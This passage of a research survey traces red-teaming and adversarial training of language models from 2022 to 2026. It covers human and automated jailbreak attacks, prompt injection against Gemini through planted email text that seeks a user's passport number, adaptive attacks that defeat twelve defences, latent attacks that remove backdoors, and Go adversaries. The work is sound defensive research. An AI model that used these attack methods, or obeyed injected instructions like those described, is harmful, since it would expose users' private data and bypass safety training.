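The last column uses the preference model's score for the worst reply in each conversation, which is an awkward measure for the RLHF models because they were trained to raise that score. Workers also rated their own success from 0 to 4, and these ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. The ratings may have been too noisy to reveal one. When reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks again, their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So RLHF likely made larger models harder to attack, but this is not certain.

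Rejection sampling gave the best protection at most sizes, though Ganguli and colleagues thought it often did so by making the model evasive. At 52 billion parameters, the RLHF model did as well. The prompted models did no better than the plain ones. This surprised the team because the same prompt had greatly reduced toxic output in earlier tests on a fixed set of inputs. As with image classifiers, a defence that passed a static test gave little protection against people who could adapt their attacks.

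The collection had gaps that more attacks of the same kind might not have filled. The models could write code, but no worker asked for malicious code. Anthropic's staff found that the RLHF model would produce offensive text when asked to play a malevolent character, but the data had no attacks of this kind. Some workers, who earned more by finishing faster, kept reusing one sentence with a word or two changed.

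### Language models as attackers

At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, replaced the human attackers with a program. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier decided whether each answer was offensive. The attacker and the chatbot were both based on Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights. Perez and colleagues compared four ways of producing the questions:

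- **Zero-shot generation.** The attacker simply continued a list of questions to ask someone. Of 500,000 questions, 3.7% drew an offensive answer, which gave 18,444 failures.
- **Few-shot generation.** Each new prompt included five earlier questions, chosen mostly from those that had worked. This raised the success rate and kept about the same variety.
- **Supervised learning.** The team fine-tuned the attacker on the successful questions. It succeeded about as often as with few-shot generation, but its questions were more alike.
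- **Reinforcement learning.** The team rewarded the attacker for drawing offensive answers and penalised it for moving too far from its original way of writing. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of questions succeeded.

The questions behind that last success rate had little variety. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of them, and most of those were variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The attacker was repeatedly exploiting one weakness, as Redwood's contractors had done with their favourite trick. With the strongest penalty tested, the questions were about as varied as those in an earlier collection written by paid workers, and about as likely to succeed.

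Perez and colleagues never retrained the chatbot, so the attacker could keep repeating attacks that worked. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) still described automated attackers that either repeated known strategies or invented new ones that failed. To address this, OpenAI added a reward for attacks that differed from earlier ones.

The automated search found things that people had missed. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases most closely linked to offensive answers, and 37 of them never occurred in the human collection. Using other prompts and checks, they also found failures unrelated to offensive language. The chatbot copied at least 13 consecutive words from its training text in 1,709 answers. In 3,206 of 100,000 answers, it gave out phone numbers, some of which belonged to real people. Several findings suggested repairs. For example, one offensive joke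 appeared 546 times in the training text, and a developer could remove it.

Automated red-teaming still needed human judgement, because it could only find what the classifier flagged as harmful. Classifiers also raise false alarms. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) includes an example in which a classifier gave a 0.99 probability of toxicity to a chatbot's polite explanation that cats cannot be friends with people. Reviewers can discard false alarms, but they do not see the harmful answers that the classifier marks as safe.

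Perez and colleagues also suggested training the attacker and the chatbot together to find and fix each failure in turn, but did not try it. *GPT-Red* (2026) applied this kind of self-play on a large scale.

### The case for red-teaming

By 2023, red-teaming had become a normal part of releasing a model. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, seven months before it launched GPT-4. The experts tested early versions and then versions with safety measures still in development, so at least some of the attacks targeted recent weights. Meta had more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, attack its Llama 2 models, and trained the models on what they found.

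The training worked against the attacks it covered. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that each new version rejected, on average, 90% of the prompts that had succeeded against earlier ones. Meta also counted how many successful prompts an expert could write per hour, which is a better test because the expert can adapt to the new version. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that chatbots trained only to be helpful were far easier to attack than those also trained on red-team data.

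This protection took far fewer resources than adversarial training had for image classifiers. Training did not have to pause for an attack search, and the company could reuse the same transcripts to train one model after another. Anthropic's models with 13 or 52 billion weights did as well or better on standard language tests after RLHF, although smaller ones did worse. For the price of a modest data-collection project, a developer could get a chatbot to refuse most plainly worded harmful requests. Researchers later took up the separate, statistical question of how far a red-teaming campaign can show that a model is safe.

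### The attacks of 2023

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) pointed out that almost all the evidence that these models were harmless came from test cases people had designed. They asked how the models would behave on worst-case inputs. The first results looked reassuring, because the best published program for attacking text succeeded in at most 8% of attempts against Vicuna, an open chatbot trained to avoid harmful output.

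The attack could have failed against the chatbot Vicuna because Vicuna was robust or because the attack was weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built a test with known solutions. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2, a small older model, produce a particular unlikely word, and then ran the published attacks on the same problems. The best attack solved 11% of them, and only 31% when it could change ten times as much text as necessary. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore very weak evidence that Vicuna was robust.

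Carlini and colleagues then attacked chatbots that accept pictures as well as text. Using PGD on the pictures, they made all four systems they tested produce the chosen harmful text every time. The networks were evidently as fragile as image classifiers, and only the difficulty of searching through words had hidden this. They conjectured that a better search would break text-only models too.

A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that they were right. The team's program searched for jailbreaks on small open models, whose weights anyone can download, and many of the results also worked on commercial chatbots that the program had never had access to. When the team tried several of these prompts on each harmful request and counted a success if any of them worked, the attack success rate was 86.6% for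 GPT-3.5, nearly 50% for GPT-4 and only 2.1% for Anthropic's newer Claude 2. The rates for OpenAI's models may be high partly because one of the open models, Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

Zou and colleagues told the companies about their prompts before publishing, and expected those prompts to stop working. But a developer who blocks or trains on a list of prompts has defended only against a static attack, and the program could be run again to find more. Before this program, finding a new jailbreak took human ingenuity, which limited the supply and made it reasonable to train mainly on attacks people had thought of.

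People could also still devise attacks that worked. *Jailbroken* (2023) tested attacks designed around two general weaknesses of safety training. They succeeded on more than 96% of harmful prompts, including all those taken from the developers' own red-teaming, which the models had supposedly learned to refuse. One weakness is that pre-training covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) studies the same mismatch by testing whether attacks that a model resists one at a time succeed when combined. Image classifiers trained on both rotations and pixel changes had been fooled in a similar way, by a partial rotation combined with partial pixel changes.

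### An attempt at adversarial training

Zou and colleagues ended by asking whether developers could train models against such attacks, as they had done with images. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tried to answer this within weeks in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, but were hampered by the computation needed to generate each attack. Even strong adversarial training on images uses fewer than ten gradient calculations per attack. Zou and colleagues' program ran its models 513,000 times to produce one attack text, which could take hours on several graphics processors. Seven-step PGD could attack all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures with 350,000 gradient calculations, each on a far smaller network.

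Jain and colleagues therefore left out the attack step. They took harmful prompts from the collection that Ganguli and colleagues had published, paired each with a refusal, and mixed them into the ordinary fine-tuning data so that they made up a fifth of the examples. The model was LLaMA, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights. They then measured how often it complied with harmful requests, both as written and with an automated attack added:

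| Training | Complied, no attack | Complied, under attack | Score for ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95% | 96% | 48.5% |
| Harmful prompts mixed in from the start | 94% | 96% | 45.0% |
| Harmful prompts mixed in after ordinary fine-tuning | 89% | 95% | 47.4% |

The training made almost no difference under attack. This is weaker evidence against red-team data than it seems, because the model had hardly learned to refuse and still complied with 89% of harmful requests when nobody attacked it. The experiment therefore could not show whether well-trained refusals would hold under attack. Stronger training, which also pushed the model away from the harmful replies in the collection, made it answer nearly everything by repeating single words such as "cannot".

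Simple filters did much better. The automated prompts looked like gibberish, and a check for improbable text caught nearly all of them, but it also flagged between 6% and 9% of ordinary requests. Having another model paraphrase each prompt cut the success rate of each attack attempt on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same as with no attack, but made Vicuna's ordinary answers about 10% worse. Because attacks took so much computation and filters worked so well, Jain and colleagues judged large-scale adversarial training unappealing for language models. They expected that to change if someone found a much faster way to search for attacks, or an approximation good enough to train on.

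## 2023 to 2026: Making attacks cheap enough to train language models on

Jain and colleagues expected adversarial training to become attractive for language models only if researchers found a much faster attack, or a good enough approximation to one. In 2024, researchers tried both. One team kept unfinished text attacks and improved them a little at each training step, much as "free" training had done with images. Others returned to continuous attacks, which users can't type but which take far less computation. These methods let researchers train models with several billion weights on fresh attacks.

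Most of this research measures the attack success rate per scenario, where each harmful request is one scenario. An attack may test thousands of candidate prompts before submitting one for scoring.

### A pool of text attacks

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard test of how models respond to requests for 510 kinds of harmful behaviour. It also introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which trains a model on text attacks while greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a program from Zou and colleagues, keeps updating them. GCG adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and changes the tokens round by round to make the model more likely to begin its reply with a chosen harmful opening. A full attack takes 500 rounds, which is about 20 minutes for a model with 7 billion weights on an A100, a graphics processor for data centres.

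R2D2 avoids running full attacks:

1. Fill a pool with 180 attacks, each consisting of a harmful request, an added string and the harmful opening it aims for.
2. Draw 8 attacks from the pool and improve each with 5 rounds of GCG against the current weights.
3. Compute the loss on these 8 attacks and on some ordinary requests, and adjust the weights once.
4. Put the improved attacks back in the pool, and return to step 2.
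5. After every 50 weight updates, restart a fifth of the pool from scratch to keep the attacks varied.

The loss has three terms:

$$L = \underbrace{-\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid x)\big)}_{\text{away}} \;\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(r\mid x)}_{\text{toward}} \;\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(a\mid q)}_{\text{utility}}$$

Here x is an attacked request, t is the harmful opening, r is a fixed refusal, and a is a good answer to an ordinary request q. The away term is 2.3 when the model gives the harmful opening a probability of 0.9, and 0.01 when the probability is 0.01, so it has little effect once an attack has stopped working. The utility term discourages the model from refusing everything.

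The full run made 500 weight updates, so it used 500 × 8 × 5 = 20,000 rounds of GCG. Running a complete attack each time would have taken 2 million rounds, or about 1,300 processor-hours. The actual training took 128 processor-hours (16 hours on eight processors). Its attacks were weaker than complete ones, but they carried over from one step to the next and kept improving.

GCG succeeded with 5.9% of its finished prompts against the trained model, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 13B, the next most resistant model. R2D2 also improved robustness against every other attack Mazeika and colleagues tried, but less so for attacks unlike GCG, especially PAIR and TAP, in which another language model rewrites the request in ordinary language. They suggested training on several kinds of attack at once, as Tramèr and Boneh had done with images.

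### Attacking the embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced GCG with PGD on the embeddings. Their method, CAT, starts from a harmful request x, a safe reply y and a harmful reply ŷ. It takes ten steps of the form

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

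and keeps the change to each token's embedding within a length ε. In image training, the attack only has to move the network away from the right answer. A language model can move away from a refusal by producing gibberish, which harms nobody, so this attack aims at a particular harmful reply.

Each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the model, or 20 passes for the whole attack. The five rounds of GCG in R2D2 need 2,570. The training step then minimises

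$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) \;+\; \log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log p_\theta(a\mid q)$$

These are again toward, away and utility terms, but this away term has no lower bound, so a model could keep lowering its loss by making the harmful reply less likely. In early experiments, models that did this stopped answering ordinary requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore limited how far the toward and away terms could each lower the loss, and used seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

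A second version, CAPO, needs no ordinary examples, because it compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training. Let h measure how far training has raised the odds of the safe reply over the harmful one:

$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_{0}(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{p_{0}(\hat y\mid x)}, \qquad L = \Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The copy, p₀, receives the request without the attack. With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the odds of a safe reply under attack are e² ≈ 7.4 times the original odds without it. Increasing h further raises the loss, so training doesn't push the model towards refusing everything.

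Most of the improvement came from the attacks. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma, a model with 2 billion weights, on the same data without attacks, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points. When they included a single-step attack, it fell by 62.5 points. However, they tested the single-step version only against GCG, and image models trained with single-step attacks had failed against stronger ones.

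### Attacking deeper layers

The embeddings are the first set of numbers inside a language model. Each later layer computes a new set from the previous one. These later sets, called activations, tend to represent the text more abstractly. Latent adversarial training attacks the activations instead of the embeddings. Casper and colleagues used it on language models in early 2024, with an attack that made the desired output less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used an attack designed to elicit a particular harmful reply.

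To write this down, split the model into an early part f, which turns the prompt into activations, and a late part g, which turns activations into a reply. The attack step looks for

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \hat y\big)$$

and the training step chooses the weights that minimise the loss for the safe reply, L(g(f(x) + δ*), y). The attack changes only the activations that belong to the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues got the best results by attacking four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own limit. For protection against jailbreaks they attacked the embeddings too. The untargeted attack of Casper and colleagues gave similar protection in some tests and much less in others.

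Latent attacks can also find failures that a search through prompts would probably miss. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that a secret trigger in the input activates. An attacker who works with text has to guess the trigger, while a latent attack can try to produce the behaviour directly. Sheshadri and colleagues used latent attacks to remove backdoors with a training program that had no access to the triggers.

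### Costs and results

The table shows results for three models before and after training. PAIR and GCG are attacks that use real text. MT-Bench tests conversation and is scored here out of 10. The last column shows the share of harmless requests the model refused.

| Model and training | Model passes in training | GCG success per scenario | PAIR success per scenario | MT-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
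|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, before | – | 75% | 87.5% | 7.3 | 0% |
| R2D2 version of Zephyr | 166 million | 0% | 40% or 60% | 5.7 | 57.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 0.23 million | 5% | 10% | 5.5 | 1% |
| Phi-3-mini, before | – | 25% | 40% | 8.1 | 2.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0.55 million | 0% | 0% | 7.5 | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B, before | – | 19.7% | 8.9% | 8.4 | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal training without attacks | 1 unit | 3.9% | 14.3% | 8.4 | 0% |
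| Llama 3 8B, embedding and latent attacks | 9 units | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.3 | 0.2% |

The Llama figures come from Sheshadri and colleagues, who used different requests and a different automatic judge, so they are not comparable with the rest. They reported compute only relative to plain refusal training, and R2D2 on the older Llama 2 used 6,558 times as much. The other figures come from Xhonneux and colleagues, who give two different success rates for PAIR against R2D2.

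It is also uncertain how much computation R2D2 needs. Xhonneux and colleagues took their settings from the published code and counted 2,000 updates with 32 attacks each. Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 updates with 8 attacks each, which would need about 10 million passes, still more than 40 times as many as CAT. The number of passes is a poor guide to training time, because a processor can run many of them in parallel. Sheshadri and colleagues needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer processor-hours. CAT took 3.2 seconds per update on one A100, or about 42 minutes for 780 updates. It was this fast partly because it adjusted only a small set of added weights and stored the model at low precision.

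R2D2's most obvious defect was over-refusal. The trained model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when the same request began with "Could you please". The harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, and the model had partly learned to refuse commands. When Xhonneux and colleagues rephrased harmful requests politely, it complied with 12.5% of them, although GCG had not succeeded once. Jia and Liang's reading models had learned a similar shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence of every paragraph.

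Standard tests had missed this because they usually leave out the chat template, the markers that identify text as a user's message. With the template in place, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions, while Zephyr without adversarial training refused none. The Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217, although CAT looks much better than R2D2 in the table.

The success rates of 0% also call for some caution, because Xhonneux and colleagues tested only 40 harmful requests. An attack that works 7% of the time would fail on all 40 about once in 20 tests. A fourth attack, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, succeeded on 17.5% of requests against the CAPO version of Phi-3-mini. Results also varied between models. CAT cut GCG's success rate against Mistral 7B from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%.

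In the Llama 3 results, refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement against GCG. The latent and embedding attacks mattered more against PAIR, which succeeded more often after refusal training alone than before it. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their judge tended to count failed attacks as successful, so the true success rates may be lower. Testing by hand, they also found some kinds of prompt that still got past the trained model.

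Whatever the method, a developer has to repeat the training for every new model. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), compares this with adding checks around the model, which requires few resources at first but can multiply the computation for every request.

### Why attacks on embeddings help against text

For the models with 7 billion weights, CAT let each embedding move by at most 5% to 7.5% of the typical embedding length. Two embeddings of equal length that point in unrelated directions are √2 ≈ 1.4 lengths apart, so replacing a word with an unrelated one moves its embedding roughly 19 to 28 times the limit. The allowed changes probably never produce a readable prompt other than the original, so it is surprising that training on them gives any protection against GCG or PAIR.

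*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for a much simpler model. The model's prompt is a list of worked examples followed by a question, such as 1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 → 12, 5 → ?. The model must infer the rule and answer 15. In the theory, each input is a list of numbers, and a matrix turns it into an embedding. During training, the attacker can move the embedding of every example by up to ε. In the test, the attacker instead changes the last few examples themselves, much as GCG adds tokens to the end of a prompt.

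Fu and Wang prove an upper limit on the model's error in that test, and the limit falls as the ε used in training grows. For some intuition, suppose the matrix at most doubles the length of any change. Then any input change of length 0.5 or less moves the embedding by at most 1, so a model that withstands all embedding changes up to 1 also withstands those input changes, even though its training included none of them.

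The limit also depends on how much the matrix stretches each direction, and is lowest when it stretches none by very much or very little. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty for uneven stretching to CAT. In tests with six language models and six kinds of jailbreak, CAT with this penalty gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness than CAT alone.

The attacker in the theory changes lists of numbers gradually instead of swapping words, so the theory leaves out the discreteness of text that made the problem hard. Lowering the upper limit on the error also does not guarantee that the error itself falls. The proof therefore explains how robustness to gradual changes in the embeddings can carry over to gradual changes in the input, but it explains less about robustness to rewordings.

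The experiments fit that reading fairly well. Across several versions of Gemma, Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under continuous attack and the loss under GCG, which follows the model's gradients. CAT sometimes gave little protection against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request. When they removed the limit on the continuous attack, it broke every model, with or without adversarial training. That is reassuring in one way, because a model that only masked its gradients might have survived.

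One remedy is to train on both kinds of attack. MixAT, which Dékány and colleagues published in 2025, uses both jailbreak prompts and altered embeddings. According to Fu and Wang, this improves on training with continuous attacks on embeddings alone. The text attacks can cover some of the large jumps between wordings, and the continuous ones cover the space around each prompt, but somebody still has to supply the right kinds of rewording.

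### Larger models and larger budgets

All of these experiments used models that were small by the standards of commercial chatbots. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied how adversarial training changes with model size in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025). They used models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion weights. They turned most of them into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, which let them measure success exactly and compare models of very different sizes.

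Size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, GCG succeeded in almost 100% of scenarios against the smallest Pythia model and in fewer than 20% against the largest. On spam, it did better against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million.

The team then trained the classifiers in rounds. Each round added 200 new attacks against the current model to a pool and trained on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some without attacks. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because each round required more. Larger models that started out more robust than smaller ones stayed more robust, but the gap didn't widen.

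Larger models improved more against some attacks that differed from those in training. After training on strings added at the end of a message, they also resisted strings inserted shortly before the end, while small models improved slowly against these or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues also compared the budgets of the two sides. For a spam classifier of a given size, they measured how much computation A an attacker needs to succeed in 2% of scenarios after the defender has spent D on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales the results lay roughly along straight lines, which corresponds to

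$$A = c\,D^{\,s}$$

and the slope s was below 1 for every size. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. When both sides double their budgets, the attacker's success rate goes up. The slope was even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one in training.

However, the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates from classifiers trained on GCG attacks, and Howe and colleagues point out that continuous attacks, which need less compute, might improve the trend for the defender.

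### Gemini against static and adaptive attacks

Google DeepMind applied adversarial training to Gemini, a widely used model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on Gemini when it works with a user's email or calendar. In a typical scenario, the user asks for a summary of the latest email, which comes from an attacker and contains text meant to make Gemini send the attacker the user's passport number. The attacker doesn't know the number or the earlier conversation, so the same text has to work in many conversations.

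The team built the training data in three steps:

1. They generated varied conversations with different tools and different kinds of private information.
2. They ran several attack programs to find texts that worked, and used these to generate many thousands more.
3. They produced a good response to each attack by adding a warning to the prompt, and kept only responses that ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked.

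Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on these pairs and also used adversarial training with reinforcement learning. The pairs were a fixed collection, but the attacks used to make them were much stronger than those in earlier lists of jailbreaks.

In a static test of 1,799 prompts with attacks built against Gemini 2.0, 92% succeeded against that model but only 18% against Gemini 2.5. The team then let three attack programs adapt to Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often each program's best single text succeeded, counted per conversation.

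| Attack | Email, 2.0 | Email, 2.5 | Calendar, 2.0 | Calendar, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (ordinary language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic (ordinary language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search (random-looking tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Training stopped nearly all the attacks that look like gibberish, even with the calendar tool. It helped much less against TAP, and hardly at all in the calendar scenario. TAP also needed fewer queries to find its best text against Gemini 2.5 (2,160 in both scenarios) than against Gemini 2.0 (2,700 and 4,320). Shi and colleagues write that the static test alone would have led them to overestimate the model's robustness.

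The two models differ in many ways besides this training. Gemini 2.5 is more capable, and the team had noticed that models which follow instructions better can be easier to attack, because they also follow the attacker's instructions better. The team suspects this hid part of the training's benefit. The test also used the same attack programs as the training, so an unfamiliar method might succeed more often than any in the table.

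Adversarial training apparently did not make Gemini 2.5 Flash less useful. The model matched other leading models on a public leaderboard where users compare answers, and Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss on other tasks. They take this as evidence against the common view that adversarial training always makes a model worse. Tsipras and colleagues had proved that accuracy and robustness conflict in an artificial task where the useful features were fragile, but their proof does not imply the same conflict for an assistant that has to ignore instructions in an email.

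Other protections could make up for some of the weakness. A warning in the prompt not to reveal private information cut TAP's success rate with the calendar to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. But users sometimes want an assistant to share private information, and the team thought the warning might work less well against multi-step attacks.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

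In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had done for image-classifier defences in 2018. Most of the twelve had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The researchers attacked some with a model trained by reinforcement learning and others with a search program in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts. They also ran a competition with over 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

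| Type of defence | Defences | Adaptive attack success rate per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95%, above 95%, 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden check | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95%, every case tested |

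Static attacks had succeeded far less often, in as few as 1% of cases against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and in 2% against Meta SecAlign. MELON runs the model a second time on a different task to check whether it still follows the attacker's instructions. The search program defeated MELON in 76% of scenarios without information about this check, and in 95% with it.

On a selection of scenarios that both attempted, the search program succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Unlike with image classifiers, people were the stronger attackers, so a defender who trains a language model only on automated attacks is training it on weaker attacks than it will face.

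Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten at all, so these figures do not measure how much a defence slows an attacker down. The attacker model made 32 series of five attempts in each scenario, or 160 in total. An attack that works only 2% of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 160 independent attempts, but a static test that tries each prompt once would report a 2% success rate. Part of the difference between static and adaptive rates therefore comes from repeated attempts, which real attackers can also make.

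The three defences that rely on training all used attacks that were weak or prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues compare them with image classifiers trained on weak attacks, and argue that only training that searches for new attacks as it runs has produced real robustness. The twelve defences they tested included no language-model method that works this way, so the study neither confirms nor refutes the claims made for R2D2, CAT, latent adversarial training and MixAT. These methods might also fail such tests, since the defences in the study had looked strong against the attacks their designers chose.

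### The case for simpler goals

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on continuous or latent adversarial training, argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that the field cannot yet measure the problem it is trying to solve. Before researchers can measure how easily an attacker gets a harmful reply from a chatbot, they have to agree on what counts as harmful. If two teams define it differently, comparing their attack success rates is a poor way to judge which model is more robust.

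In one of their examples, some benchmarks count it as a failure when a model reproduces copyrighted text. If the developer never trained the model to avoid this, it will reproduce such text without any attack, and its score will make it look less robust when the result reflects the developer's choice. Automatic judges add further errors, and if the judge is a commercial model, the company that owns it may change it without notice.

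Weak attacks also make defences hard to evaluate. Researchers could check an image classifier for gradient masking by removing the limit on how much an attack could change the image, since an unlimited attack should always succeed. Text attacks already have almost no such limit, yet automated ones often fail even against undefended models, so the same check cannot show whether a model is robust or the attack is weak.

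Schwinn and colleagues propose that researchers test one kind of harm at a time, prefer attack goals that a program can check, and work on open models that others can attack. StruQ's designers had used such a goal, in which the attacker tries to make the model print a fixed phrase. Because a program can check whether the phrase appeared, Nasr and colleagues could show beyond dispute that the defence failed.

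Easily measured goals can lead researchers away from the real problem. For a decade, image researchers had a clear target in limits on pixel changes, but networks that met it still failed against rotations. Schwinn and colleagues accept that such limits were incomplete and want simple tests alongside broader ones. They think the greater danger is repeating the early years of image research, when defences with impressive scores failed one after another and left little for later work to build on.

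## 2022 to 2026: Training attacker and defender together

PGD finds new attacks whenever an image classifier's weights change. Developers of language models can do something similar by training a second model to attack the first, so that each keeps adjusting to the other. Some of the clearest evidence on how well this works comes from the board game Go. Its rules determine who has won, so nobody has to judge whether an attack succeeded, and a program can play itself as often as its developer's computing budget allows.

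### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players place stones on a grid, each trying to control more of the board and capturing the other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any person. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A program that reached this point would have no weakness for an opponent to exploit.

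Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether they could train an adversary to beat KataGo. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. Because the adversary started with no skill at Go, the team first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

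The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 20 GPU-days (one graphics processor running for 20 days), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing while doing so could still change the result, and trained another adversary. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

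KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move, and about 64 are enough to make it superhuman. The second adversary won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 72% of 50 games when it examined 10 million, which can take over an hour per move. Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of what KataGo's training took. The adversary was otherwise bad at Go and lost to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy by studying its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

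### Three defences for Go

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training it against the ring trick by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the trick was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days. The retrained adversary used a slightly different form of the same trick and won 47% of 400 games against the new version while KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

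Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. They trained new adversaries against each:

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games the adversary won | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
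| Nine rounds of attack and defence, fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Different network design | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The adversary in the first row used a new trick that made KataGo give away two stones for no reason, while all the others captured rings of stones.

The nine rounds are the closest to adversarial training as image researchers practise it. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. KataGo played about 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. The final version lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. But an adversary that had never played the intermediate versions beat it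 81% of the time, using a different arrangement of the ring. People find all these arrangements about equally easy to handle, because they can capture the stones inside the ring first.

The rounds did make KataGo harder to beat. The fresh adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The 5% in the table also understates how much compute the attack took relative to the defence, since most of the defender's compute had gone into learning Go. The nine rounds added about 6,600 GPU-days, and the fresh adversary took 1,401, or about a fifth of that. The defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, and the new version lost 66% of its games against the original.

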